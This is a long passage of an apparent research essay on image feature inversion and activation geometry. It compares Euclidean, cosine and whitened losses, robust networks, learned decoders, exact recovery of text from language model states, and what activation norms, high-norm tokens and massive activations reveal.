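Park and colleagues' causal inner product also whitens, but with the covariance of the word vectors. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) explains that this covariance counts each word in the vocabulary once, however rare it is. Under this inner product, the length of an activation is proportional to how widely it spreads the scores of different words, so a change in the activation counts as large if it has a large effect on the output.

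The atlas matrix comes from the activations, so a change counts as large if photographs rarely produce it. If photographs hardly vary along some direction and that direction doesn't affect the network's output, the atlas's whitening gives it a large weight, while a measure based on output gives it none. Park and colleagues derive their measure from assumptions about which concepts can vary freely, while the reason for whitening the atlas is that the pictures looked better.

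Some independent evidence suggests that whitening helps to find meaningful features. *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on whitened activations and tested how well their single best component could identify a known concept. With whitening, the score rose from 0.754 to 0.809, while the share of variance explained by the reconstruction fell slightly. However, this result concerns finding features, not synthesising images.

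### Equal errors with unequal effects

Squared distance penalizes all errors of the same size equally, but some may affect a network's output more than others. The best-studied example comes from sparse autoencoders for language models, which rebuild an activation from a small number of components and usually train on squared error. In 2024, Wes Gurnee found that replacing GPT-2's activations with the rebuilt versions changed the model's next-word probabilities much more than substituting random points at the same distance from the original activations.

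Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, confirmed the result and traced much of it to the choice of random points. Gurnee's points were equally likely to lie in any direction, whereas real activations favour some directions. Lee and Heimersheim drew new random changes with the same covariance as real activations and applied them to about 2 million words and word fragments. At equal length, these changes affected the output more than Gurnee's kind did, and generally about as much as the autoencoder's errors. Their effects nearly matched in the middle of the network, but the agreement varied by layer.

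This supports the claim that equal distances have unequal effects, but it fits poorly with the argument about variance, because the changes that mattered more were concentrated in high-variance directions. At least in GPT-2, the extra weight that squared distance gives those directions may therefore be appropriate, and whitening would reduce that weight.

Another result from Lee and Heimersheim fits the loss explanation better. Changes that subtracted part of the original activation affected the output more than changes of the same length that did not. They connect this with Jack Lindsey's finding that removing a feature has a much greater effect than doubling it. Squared distance is the same for both errors. If image networks behave in the same way, Euclidean matching penalizes overly strong responses too heavily.

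A large distance can also be nearly harmless. Lee and Heimersheim discuss autoencoders trained to preserve the model's output instead of its activations. Their reconstructions tend to have large squared errors but barely change the next-word probabilities.

Covariance may not account for everything. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, moved activations in an early layer in steps of 0.5 and recorded where the last layer's activations changed fastest. This happened after 41 steps on average when they moved towards another real activation, and after 52 when they moved towards a random point drawn with the same mean and covariance. Small changes around a real activation had little effect in any direction. However, moving from one activation towards another also subtracts part of the first. Lee and Heimersheim found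 almost no difference between real and covariance-matched directions once they removed that component, so it's unclear how much of the gap is due to the target being a real activation.

The errors left by squared-error training are also partly predictable. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* shows that a linear function of the original activation can predict about half of the autoencoder's error vector and over 90 per cent of the variation in its length. By analogy, the last 10 or 20 per cent of error in an inversion could well be systematic, with the same kinds of features reconstructed badly every time.

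More recent work measures errors by their effect on the output. A network's output probabilities determine a matrix F, called the Fisher information. A small change d in an activation shifts those probabilities by about ½dᵀFd in KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. If F has the values 4 and 0.04 along two directions, a change of length 0.1 shifts the probabilities by about 0.02 in the first direction and 0.0002 in the second. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (Picozzi, 2026) tested this formula in 99 combinations of model, layer depth and prompt, covering 11 language models. The ratio of measured to predicted change had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224.

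In *Fisher-IRG*, Tanvir and Zhong (2026) extend this approach to vision models and again find that movements of similar Euclidean size can have substantially different effects on predictions. They also explain that variance is an unreliable substitute for importance, because features may vary a lot along a direction that reflects something irrelevant, such as lighting, and hardly at all along one that strongly affects the prediction.

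These results are also a problem for cosine similarity. *Prompt Geometry* (2026) points out that Euclidean and cosine distances between prompt embeddings are both defined without reference to the model that reads them, so there is no reason to expect either distance to track the model's response. A loss based on F would not necessarily give readable images either. It would leave h free to move in every direction that doesn't affect the output, which would enlarge the set of preimages, and networks already give unreadable metamers the right label.

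### The test on AlexNet

Deep inversions match their targets fairly closely, which they shouldn't if the Euclidean loss caused the failure by stopping the search early. A search stuck at a cosine of 0.1 would have a squared error of at least 99 per cent of the target's squared length, whereas the errors in AlexNet's deep layers were between 10 and 20 per cent with a suitable prior. At those errors, the best length for h is only 5 to 11 per cent shorter than the target. Stray responses in silent units can't have added up to much either, because they are part of the same error. The metamer studies got even closer matches in newer networks, but the images were still unreadable.

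Mahendran and Vedaldi tried the L-BFGS-B optimiser in place of their usual gradient descent. It worked better for generating textures, but they saw no significant benefit for inversion in preliminary experiments.

This rules out the simplest form of the explanation, that Euclidean matching fails because it never reaches the target. Two weaker forms are still possible. First, the small remaining error may contain most of what a viewer needs, as in the example with the two variances, though this seems less likely for the metamers, given how closely they match. Second, squared distance may lead the search to a worse preimage than a direction objective would. If h shrinks early on and then grows back, the final image may depend on which noise patterns survived the shrinking. The final error can't show this, since it is low for every good preimage.

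### What modified losses should produce

Each proposed mechanism suggests a change to the Euclidean loss that should make the images more readable, if that mechanism is the cause:

| Loss | What it changes | Expected result if the mechanism is to blame |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised: distance between h/‖h‖ and v/‖v‖ | Removes the reward for shrinking | Images as readable as those from the cosine, since the objective is the same |
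| Masked: squared differences only where v is active | Ignores stray responses | Readable images with the right strengths, but with extra content |
| Whitened: (h − v)ᵀS(h − v) | Gives all directions equal weight | Readable images that recover details plain matching misses |

A test of these losses should also include the plain dot product for comparison. At fc8, scores can be negative and few are exactly zero, so a researcher using the masked loss has to decide what counts as silent. S heavily penalises activations in directions that photographs rarely use, so the whitened loss would act partly as an image prior, which would make a good result hard to interpret.

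There is also a way to vary the length penalty gradually. Maximising h·v − (c/2)‖h‖² gives ordinary Euclidean matching when c = 1 and the plain dot product when c = 0. For values in between, completing the square shows that it is the same as minimising

‖h − v/c‖²

With c = 0.1, for example, this is Euclidean matching with a target ten times as long. Multiplying the loss by c keeps the pull towards v constant, so the prior doesn't lose influence as the target grows. If the length penalty is what makes images unreadable, they should become steadily more readable as c falls.

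Oz and colleagues came close to running this test when they rescaled a DINO embedding before inverting it with squared distance. On this view, shrinking the target should have made the images worse and enlarging it should have made them better, but they treated both changes as sources of error. When the target had the correct length, and with their strong prior, removing the length penalty did not obviously improve the images.

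## The view that the image prior and the network decide the outcome

Oz and colleagues found that squared distance and the cosine give similar images once the prior is strong, so activation length and the choice of loss may have little effect on how readable the images are. The classic inversions may look bad because their priors were weak and their networks unsuitable. If so, a researcher should be able to get readable images by keeping the Euclidean loss and changing only the network.

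### The same loss on robust networks

Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) ran this comparison in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*. They trained one ResNet50 normally and another adversarially, then inverted the last hidden layer of each. Most of their results come from a simplified ImageNet with nine broad classes, such as dogs, birds and insects, but they report nearly identical results for the full dataset.

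In adversarial training, Engstrom and colleagues allowed each photograph to change by a Euclidean distance of up to 3, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over a 224 by 224 colour image, the largest allowed change shifts each pixel value by about two brightness levels out of 256.

Each inversion used two test photographs, a source and a target. Starting from the source, the pixels were changed over 10,000 steps to minimise the Euclidean distance between h and the target's activation v, with no image prior. With the standard network, h came close to v, but the image often still looked like the source. With the robust network, the image came to match the target in its main content, though not in its details, whether the search began from a photograph or from random noise. Inversion with the robust network also worked for photographs of things outside the training classes and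 for structured random patterns, so the network was not just producing typical members of its nine classes.

In another experiment, they limited how far the image could move from the source. With the standard network, h could get close to v even when the image had barely moved, but with the robust network, h stayed well away from v until the limit was much larger than the changes used in training. This suggests that faint but coordinated pixel changes can move a standard network's activation almost anywhere, so the search reaches its target before the image shows anything recognisable. Adversarial training seems to make many of these faint changes ineffective, and the changes that still work are ones that people can see. This explanation is probably incomplete, because among robust networks, greater robustness did not reliably make metamers easier to recognise.

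Engstrom and colleagues also maximised single units of the same layer in both networks, again without a prior:

| Network | Minimising the distance to v | Maximising one unit |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Often still looks like the starting image | Meaningless patterns, often close to the starting image |
| Robust | Resembles the target photograph | Recognisable features, consistent across starting images |

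The outcome changed with the network under both objectives, but differed little between the objectives in either network. I find this the best evidence for the view that the loss does not cause the failure. The comparison was not a matched test, because the direction objective targeted a single unit instead of a photograph's activation, and the researchers judged the images by eye.

Averaged targets also caused little trouble. When Engstrom and colleagues inverted weighted averages of two photographs' activations, the robust network gave plausible intermediate images. The standard network gave something close to a cross-fade of the two photographs, which was also the starting point of the search.

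The robust network is less accurate than the standard one. On the full ImageNet, it classified 57.9 per cent of test images correctly, compared with 76.1 per cent. It is also a different network, so its inversions are poor evidence about what the standard network encodes. Engstrom and colleagues see adversarial training as a prior too, but one that acts on what the network learns. They argue that their images are more faithful than those from regularised searches because their search adds no prior of its own.

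Robust networks also have an advantage in inversion methods that don't search over pixels. Rojas-Gomez, Yeh and colleagues (2021), in *Inverting Adversarially Robust Networks for Image Synthesis*, trained simple networks to turn activations back into images and got better reconstructions from robust features than from standard ones.

### What a trained decoder recovers

A network that turns activations into images is called a decoder, and it learns its own image prior from the photographs it trains on. In *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, Dosovitskiy and Brox trained a separate decoder for each layer of AlexNet. A decoder f takes an activation v and produces an image in one pass, in about 5 milliseconds. Its training loss is the squared difference between the original photograph x and the reconstruction:

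‖x − f(v)‖²

The results show how much of a photograph a decoder can recover from a deep activation, but they do not test Euclidean matching, because the loss compares pixels rather than activations.

A decoder trained this way returns a blurred average. Suppose an activation is equally compatible with two photographs, and a certain pixel is black (0) in one and white (1) in the other. If the decoder outputs g for that pixel, its expected squared error is

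½g² + ½(1 − g)²

This is smallest at g = ½, where it equals 0.25, compared with 0.5 for black or white, so the decoder does best by outputting grey. More generally, the best output is the average of the natural images that could have produced the activation, weighted by how likely each one is. The average is sharp only where these images agree, so the blur gives some idea of what the activation leaves undetermined.

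The decoders' reconstructions from the convolutional layers looked very similar to the originals, although they lost fine detail with depth. At fc6, the first fully connected layer, the error was about twice that at conv5. The reconstructions from fc7 and fc8 still kept the colours and rough positions of objects. Mahendran and Vedaldi's images from the same layers are sharper but lose both the colours and the positions.

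So at least some of the colour and layout missing from the classic inversions was still present in the activations. The inversions may have missed it because it sits in the last 10 or 20 per cent of mismatch, which Euclidean matching left uncorrected. Or the search could have found unnatural patterns that produce the same responses as, say, a large red area, which a decoder trained on photographs would hardly ever choose. The first explanation would make the loss partly responsible, while the second would suggest that the prior was the problem.

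#### Colour from class scores

Dosovitskiy and Brox tested how much colour information survives at the last layer by making green and blue versions of a photograph of a red apple. They decoded each version's 1,000 class scores, and the reconstructions had accurate colours. Setting the five highest scores to zero before decoding made little difference to the reconstruction, so most of the information about the image must be in the 995 lower scores.

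A softmax turns these scores into probabilities without losing much, since the log-odds between two classes equal the difference between their scores, even when the probabilities are very small. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) uses this to recover a language model's final hidden state, up to a linear transformation, from its output probabilities.

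#### Binarised activations

Dosovitskiy and Brox also altered activations before decoding them. They binarised each activation vector by setting all its non-zero entries to the same positive value, chosen to preserve the vector's length. At fc8, where scores can be negative, they kept the signs. In a separate test, they set a random half of the entries to zero and rescaled the rest to restore the length. At fc6, binarising hardly changed the reconstruction, but deleting a random half did more damage. When they deleted only the smallest half of the non-zero entries and binarised the rest, the reconstructions from fc6 and fc7 got only slightly worse.

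Both changes preserve length and alter direction. For example, binarising (1, 1, 7, 7) gives (5, 5, 5, 5), which also has length 10 but points 37 degrees away. Deleting the second and fourth entries turns the vector by 45 degrees. These angles are similar, so if they are typical, the angle alone does not predict how much of the picture survives. Which units are active seems to matter most at these layers.

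This counts against the view that direction carries the content, at least if that means the exact direction. It also counts against the dot product, which ignores any unit that is inactive in the target and so ignores part of the pattern that the decoder relies on. The result may be specific to how AlexNet was trained, though. When Dosovitskiy and Brox trained the encoder and decoder together to reconstruct images, the reconstructions became very sensitive to the same changes.

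### Detail that the decoder supplies

A decoder may also add information that is missing from the features. Dosovitskiy and Brox showed this with HOG, the hand-designed description of edges. They computed it from greyscale versions of photographs, so the features contained no colour information. Their decoder still produced colour images, usually with the right colours for sky, sea, grass and trees. It sometimes left areas grey in images of people, and occasionally produced a wrong colour.

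They also fed the AlexNet decoders random activations, drawing each entry independently from the values it takes on real photographs. The results from conv5 looked like abstract art, but those from the fully connected layers were fairly realistic. Since no photograph lay behind these activations, much of the realism must have come from the decoder. (Doubling a random activation raised the contrast of the image without changing much else.)

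The apple experiment counts against this view. A decoder that relied on its training data would make an apple red or green, so a blue apple is good evidence that the colour came from the activation.

#### Representation autoencoders

Current decoders are much stronger, so their contribution is harder to isolate. In *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained decoders on the frozen encoders DINOv2, SigLIP2, and MAE, which learns by filling in hidden patches of images. They wanted a better internal format for image generators, though many researchers had assumed that encoders trained for meaning would discard too much detail.

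The decoder's training loss has three parts. The first is the absolute pixel difference between the reconstruction and the original image, and the second compares the two images' activations in a separate network. The third comes from a network that learns to tell reconstructions from photographs. That network can easily detect the blur that comes from averaging several possible images, so the decoder has to produce a single sharp one.

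Zheng and colleagues scored the reconstructions by FID, which compares the overall statistics of two sets of images and is lower when the sets are more alike. MAE scored 0.16, DINOv2 0.49 and SigLIP2 0.53, compared with 0.62 for the standard autoencoder used with Stable Diffusion, which is trained for reconstruction. However, the first three encoders keep 768 numbers at each of 256 positions. The total, 196,608, is the same as in a 256 by 256 colour image and nearly 200 times as many as in AlexNet's fc8, so good reconstructions are less surprising here.

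FID also measures realism, not accuracy. If a decoder replaced every dog with a different and equally realistic dog, the score could still be good. A stricter measure is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which is higher when individual pixels are closer to the original. Singh, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Baselines with Representation Autoencoders*, report both for DINOv3:

| Features given to the decoder | FID | PSNR | Approximate pixel error |
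|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | 0.60 | 18.9 dB | 11% of the brightness range |
| Sum of the last 23 layers | 0.18 | 27.0 dB | 4.5% of the brightness range |

The last layer alone gives realistic images, but their larger pixel error suggests that much of the detail comes from the decoder rather than the original image. Adding the earlier layers recovers more of the real detail without changing the encoder.

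*The Domain Is a Residue* (2026) tests what the generator contributes by giving two generators the same DINOv2 features from 50 street scenes. The representation autoencoder's decoder reaches a PSNR of 20.1, while a diffusion model, which generates an image by removing noise in steps, reaches 18.2. The diffusion model also loses lettering on signs and window details that the decoder preserves. Passing the frames through the diffusion model's compressed image format alone gives 28.8, so that format is not the main cause of the lower score. A strong generator can therefore lose detail that the features contain, as well as add detail that they lack.

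All of this supports the prior as the explanation for why the images are readable. It also means that a sharp, natural reconstruction is weak evidence about the network unless someone has checked the details against the original.

### Exact recovery of text

With text, a prior can do its work without inventing anything. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that different prompts almost always give a language model different hidden states, even at the last position alone. The proof has three main steps:

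1. For any two prompts, the squared distance between their hidden states is a very smooth (real-analytic) function of the model's weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume.
2. For any two different prompts, some choice of weights separates them, so the function is not zero everywhere. Randomly chosen initial weights therefore keep them apart with probability one.
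3. Gradient descent with ordinary step sizes does not move the weights into the exceptional set, so training preserves the property.

Nikolaou and colleagues also ran billions of comparisons on six language models and found no two prompts with the same state. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches how to extend the proof to a model's output probabilities.

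Their recovery algorithm, SIPIT, needs the hidden state at every position. Each state depends only on the tokens (words or word fragments) up to that point, so SIPIT tries candidates for the first token until one reproduces the first state, then repeats this for each later token in order.

Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, come closer to ordinary feature inversion. They search for each token's embedding, the vector that represents it at GPT-2's input, by minimising the mean squared error between last-layer hidden states. They then test the real tokens nearest to that embedding one by one. With up to 1,000 steps and 2,000 candidates per token, this recovered 66.9 per cent of ten-token prompts exactly. With 2,000 steps and 10,000 candidates, the share rose to 97.5 per cent. SIPIT, which checks real tokens throughout the search, recovered all 100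 prompts in their comparison.

Euclidean matching can recover the input exactly. At some positions, though, the search settled on an embedding that matched the target state well but led to the wrong token. These embeddings resemble the noise images that match a photograph's activation. Such errors are easy to fix for text, because the model has a fixed vocabulary and the program can check whether a real token reproduces the state. The same check isn't possible for images, because no one has a list of all natural images.

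Słowikowski and Majewski compared ways of ranking the candidates and found that the sum of absolute differences put the correct token nearer the top than either the cosine or the dot product. They measured distances between embeddings, not hidden states, but theirs is a rare direct comparison in which the direction measures did worse.

The theorem does not apply to the classic image networks because it assumes smooth activation functions, and those networks use ReLU, which is not smooth. More importantly, the theorem rules out only exact matches, while the problem with images is noise that matches nearly as well as a photograph.

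### Direction objectives without a prior

If the prior matters this much, direction objectives should also give bad images without one. Fort and Whitaker's cosine search over raw pixels produced noise-like patterns, and unit maximisation on Engstrom and colleagues' standard network was no better. Fel and colleagues put numbers on the effect for MACO, their method of fixing the wave strengths and optimising only the phases. They maximised class scores in a vision transformer and removed parts of the method in turn:

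| Version of MACO | Class score reached | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 5.1 | 211 |
| Without random crops | 8.2 | 299 |
| Without crops or added noise | 11.7 | 325 |

The last two rows also leave out a transparency mask, which had little effect. Each removal raises the score the search maximises and makes the images look less like photographs. Mahendran and Vedaldi saw the same trade-off with Euclidean matching.

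The network matters for direction objectives as well. Fel and colleagues report that Olah and colleagues' Fourier parameterisation works on VGG but fails on newer networks, however many random transformations one adds. When they used it to maximise class scores in a vision transformer, the images had far more energy at high frequencies than photographs do, which they did not see in older networks such as VGG. MACO prevents this by fixing the magnitude of each frequency to match photographs. It optimises only the phases, because people recognise objects mainly by phase.

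For feature inversion, Fel and colleagues describe the loss only as maximising similarity to the reference activations, and they show examples from the second-to-last layer of a vision transformer. They report measurements only for images of classes. Other classifiers recognised MACO's images more often than those made with the earlier Fourier method. When the images were made from a ResNet, VGG16 named the right class for 90 per cent of MACO's images and 20 per cent of the Fourier method's. For images made from a vision transformer, the figures were 50 and 30 per cent.

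Another experiment, with 174 participants, tested whether the images help people predict a network's behaviour. Participants saw two copies of a photograph with different parts covered, and chose the one that would activate a class unit more strongly. Those who had seen MACO's images did significantly better than those who had seen the Fourier images or none. Seeing the Fourier images gave no significant advantage over seeing none. Both methods used the same kind of objective, so the improvement came from the prior.

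### Matching the statistics of real activations

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) gets readable images from a squared error on activations. Its target is the typical spread of values in each channel over 50 reference photographs, such as photographs of one class, rather than the activation of a single photograph. At each step, the program sorts a channel's values over all positions in the synthesised image. It does the same for each reference photograph, averages the sorted reference lists, and computes the mean squared difference between that average and the synthesised image's list. Suppose a channel has the values (2, 9, 0, 5) at four positions, and the averaged reference values are (0, 1, 4, 7). Sorting the first list gives (0, 2, 5, 9), so the squared differences are 0, 1, 1 and 4, and the loss is 1.5.

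Sorting discards positions, so an object can appear anywhere. But a pattern repeated all over the image produces too many high values and raises the loss, which discourages the repetition common in both inversions and activation maximisation. Görgün and colleagues sum the loss over several layers and include jitter and light penalties on total variation and pixel values.

To test whether the images are recognisable, they asked a CLIP model to label them. These are the percentages it got right, with the results for photographs that the network had classified correctly in the last column:

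| Network | Fourier | MACO | VITAL | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 6.7 | 12.9 | 66.6 | 69.1 |
| ConvNeXt | 2.8 | 7.2 | 63.5 | 65.7 |
| DenseNet121 | 4.9 | 9.3 | 58.7 | 70.6 |
| ViT-L-16 | 1.7 | 3.9 | 68.2 | 64.8 |
| ViT-L-32 | 10.3 | 17.5 | 56.0 | 65.8 |

A study with 58 people gave a similar result. Participants described the images in their own words, and their descriptions were considerably closer to the true class names for VITAL's images than for images from the other methods.

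This is strong evidence that squared error on activations can produce readable images, even from networks where direction objectives do badly. It does not show that squared error is the better loss, because the reference photographs give VITAL much more information than the other methods have. For ResNet50, Görgün and colleagues found that matching the first and last blocks was enough to produce good images. The first block still holds colours and textures, so matching its statistics probably acts as an image prior.

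The method can also show things that the network does not use. If most photographs of a bird include grass, the matched statistics will include grass too. Görgün and colleagues therefore have a version that weights each activation by an estimate of how much it contributes to the unit under study. For the mushroom class "agaric", the weighted image shows mainly the cap, which suggests that the classifier makes little use of the stem. They acknowledge that the unweighted image, which shows a whole mushroom, is easier for a person to understand but less faithful to the network.

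## Whether the length of an activation carries information

If an activation's length is only a nuisance, an objective that ignores it should lose nothing. Researchers can test this without synthesising images, by checking whether the length predicts something about the input and whether changing it affects later layers. The two tests can give different results, because the length may predict something that no later layer uses.

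### Confidence and unfamiliar images

In a classifier's final layer, an activation's overall length mainly affects how confident the network is and has much less effect on which class it chooses. *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows* (2024) finds that longer activations go with larger class scores and higher probabilities.

Length also gives some indication of whether an image resembles the classifier's training data. According to *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022), training pushes a classifier towards long activations on its training images, so images unlike these tend to get shorter ones.

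The same thing happens in networks whose training loss ignores length. *On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning* trained networks with a cosine loss on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. New pictures from the same classes had slightly shorter embeddings than the training pictures, and pictures from the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 had much shorter ones. Swapping the two datasets gave the same pattern. A nearest-neighbour classifier was more often right about pictures with longer embeddings, and human labellers also agreed more about them.

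The proposed cause is that training with a cosine loss lengthens embeddings, and common kinds of picture get more training steps. In a simulation where the first class supplied about half of the data and the second about a quarter, the embeddings of the common classes grew longest. Overall length again carries information that researchers can measure, but neither the loss nor the nearest-neighbour classifier uses it.

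Length is not a very reliable signal, though. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) studies a detector that flags an image as unfamiliar if its activation lies far from those of the training classes, relative to how much activations vary in each direction. Halving the length of the unfamiliar images' activations made the detector accept all of them. Dividing every activation by its length beforehand strongly improved detection. The paper also reports that some models violate the assumption behind length-based detectors, which may need special training to work.

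*Feature Density Estimation* also improves detection by removing the activation's length. It gives the example of a perfect picture of a cat, which a detector might reject because its activation is unusually long. In both cases, direction seems to be a better guide than length to what an image shows, even when the task is to spot unfamiliar images.

### Image quality in face recognition

Face recognition systems usually compare two faces by the cosine between their embeddings. Cosine ignores an embedding's length, so the length can carry other information. *MagFace* (Meng, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) trains a network to encode image quality in it.

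MagFace builds on ArcFace, a loss that requires the embedding of each photograph of a person to point towards that person's typical direction, within a fixed margin. MagFace makes the margin stricter for longer embeddings and adds a reward for length. A clear photograph can meet the stricter margin, so its loss is lowest when its embedding is long, whereas a blurred one can't, so its loss is lower if its embedding stays short.

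Meng and colleagues divided 100,000 faces into eight groups by the length of their embeddings and averaged the pictures in each group. The average face became more detailed as the mean length rose from 23 to 37. Embeddings with a length of about 15 came from pictures that were very noisy or had no visible face. Removing the faces with the shortest embeddings reduced recognition errors more reliably than removing those ranked lowest by six other quality measures.

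When several photographs show the same person, weighting each photograph's activation by its length gives a slightly better average. On one difficult test set, this raised the share of genuine matches accepted from 89.3 to 90.2 per cent, at a false acceptance rate of one in a million.

The overall length carries information here because of the loss used in training. With an ordinary softmax loss, the length of a face's embedding had almost no relation to how well the network recognised the face. Under ArcFace, the embeddings of well-recognised faces varied widely in length. All of these systems compare faces by cosine, which doesn't use the length.

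Inverting a MagFace embedding with a cosine objective could therefore produce a clearer face than the one in the photograph. The embedding's direction would still give some hint of the photograph's quality, because MagFace also places poor photographs at a larger angle from the person's typical direction.

### High-norm tokens in vision transformers

A vision transformer represents each patch of an image as a vector called a token. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues noticed in *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023) that about 2 per cent of the tokens in DINOv2 were roughly ten times as long as the rest. These tokens stood out from around layer 15 of the 40 layers in the largest version, and appeared only after a third of the training. Of the six model sizes tested, only the three largest had them.

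The long tokens mostly sit on patches that look like their neighbours, such as plain background. Darcet and colleagues trained linear classifiers on single tokens to find out what they contained:

| What the classifier had to name | Accuracy from ordinary tokens | Accuracy from long tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the patch | 41.7% | 22.8% |
| Type of aircraft in the image | 17.1% | 79.1% |
| Type of car in the image | 10.8% | 85.2% |
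| ImageNet class | 65.8% | 69.0% |

Long tokens were also worse for reconstructing the pixels of their own patch. Darcet and colleagues think the network identifies patches that add little information and reuses their tokens to store information about the whole image. When they trained networks with a few extra tokens, called registers, that belonged to no patch, the long patch tokens disappeared.

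*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025) traced the long tokens in one OpenCLIP model to fewer than ten neurons. Copying these neurons' highest activations to another patch moved the long token there. Setting the neurons to zero reduced the model's accuracy on ImageNet by about 20 per cent, so later layers use their output. Moving the high activations to an extra blank token left accuracy unchanged.

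The neurons write large values into a few particular channels. Jiang and colleagues found that the other values in the extra token made little difference, so its main role is apparently to hold the large ones, which influence where the other tokens direct their attention. These large values are coefficients in a few directions, and although they dominate the token's length, their effect doesn't show that later layers use the overall length. A vision transformer normalises each token before the attention step, but the large values survive this, and survive in a cosine, because they are large relative to the others.

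More recent work has not settled how widespread the problem is. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) compares architectures by classing the 2 per cent of each model's tokens with the largest norms as outliers, so every model has outliers by definition. *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing* (2026) describes registers as the standard remedy but, citing DINOv3, notes that they may not be enough in larger models.

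#### What they do to an inversion

Suppose a layer has 256 tokens, 251 of length 50 and five of length 500. The five contribute 1,250,000 to the layer's squared length, and the other 251 contribute 627,500. So 2 per cent of the tokens account for two thirds of the total, and both squared distance and the dot product mostly measure how well the image matches a few patches of background.

The position of the long tokens causes further trouble. Imagine a synthesised image that reproduces the photograph well, except that its five long tokens land on different background patches. If long and ordinary tokens are at right angles, the scores are:

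| Measure | Long tokens in the right places | All five in the wrong places |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distance, as a share of the target's squared length | 0 | 1.34 |
| Dot product, as a share of an exact match | 1 | 0.33 |
| One cosine for the whole layer | 1 | 0.33 |
| Average of 256 separate cosines | 1 | 0.96 |

This image has a worse squared distance than a blank activation, which scores 1. The dot product doesn't penalise the stray long tokens, but it loses two thirds of its value because the targets at the original positions go unmatched. It also rewards lengthening the right long tokens far more than improving the ordinary ones. The mistake has a small effect only on the separate cosines, because they weight each position equally.

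This could make vision transformers harder to invert at the patch level. It can't explain the unreadable images in general, since inverting AlexNet and ResNet50 also produces them.

### Growth with depth

Activations in language models get longer from layer to layer. *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass* measures growth of about 4.5% per layer in GPT2-XL, which has 48 layers, so the last activation is about eight times as long as the first.

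Activations grow longer with depth, probably because each layer adds its result to a running total. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) shows that if each of L layers adds an independent vector of length 1, the squared lengths add up and the total has length √L, or about 6.9 after 48 layers. A longer activation is harder to turn, so a later layer must add a longer vector to change it substantially. *Residual stream norms* favours a similar explanation, that outweighing an old feature is easier for a layer than cancelling it exactly.

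How fast the length grows depends on the architecture. *Peri-LN* (2025) reports that the variance of activations stays roughly constant in transformers that normalise after each addition, but can grow exponentially during training in those that normalise only the copy passed to each sublayer. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) proves an exponential upper bound for the second kind. This growth isn't clearly a defect. *LayerRoPE* (2026) improves the performance of a model with 1.3 billion parameters, even though its method ends with four times the usual variance.

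This growth in overall length occurs across many different prompts, so it reflects a layer's depth and carries little information about the input. Ignoring it does no harm when all the activations come from one layer. But when a researcher sums squared distances over several layers, the growth gives the last layer of GPT2-XL about 68 times the weight of the first. Dividing each layer's loss by ‖v‖², as Mahendran and Vedaldi did, corrects this.

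Length can also affect the search by changing the gradient. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes length as having little effect on the forward pass but an important one on the backward pass. The gradient passing back through a normalisation layer shrinks as the activation grows, so an inversion that targets a later layer gets a weaker gradient through long activations.

#### Neurons that control confidence through length

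Some neurons make a language model less certain through its final normalisation. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) calls them entropy neurons. They lengthen the activation by adding a vector in directions that hardly affect word scores. The final LayerNorm then scales the whole activation down, including the part that does affect the scores.

Suppose the useful part has length 5 and an entropy neuron adds 12 at right angles to it. The total length is 13, so after normalisation the useful part is 5/13 as strong as it would be without the neuron. A preference of 88 to 12 per cent for one word over another falls to 68 to 32, but the order of the words stays the same. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) finds the same neurons in versions of GPT-2 without LayerNorm, where this mechanism is absent.

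The added vector turns the activation by 67 degrees, so a cosine would detect the change even though the network appears to be using overall length. If anything, the cosine exaggerates the change, since the model still ranks the same word highest.

### Massive activations

In a language model, the activations of a few tokens have entries that are far larger than all the others. *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (2025) reports that they are 1,000 to 10,000 times the typical size in their layer. These entries can stay nearly constant whatever the input is, and they act like fixed biases that steer attention towards particular tokens. Later layers use them, although they contain little information about the text.

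The origin of massive activations is fairly well understood. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) finds that they arise at a single layer in models of various sizes and families, and that residual connections carry them to later layers. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, trace them to one input channel of one feed-forward layer. When that channel's value is extreme enough, the layer's output contains massive activations.

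It is less clear why models develop massive activations. Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, report that their rise during training closely tracks the model's resistance to adversarial changes in its input embeddings. They argue that massive activations move the model away from points where its neurons switch on or off. The result concerns language models and doesn't involve inversion, so it doesn't establish a connection with the readable inversions of robust image networks.

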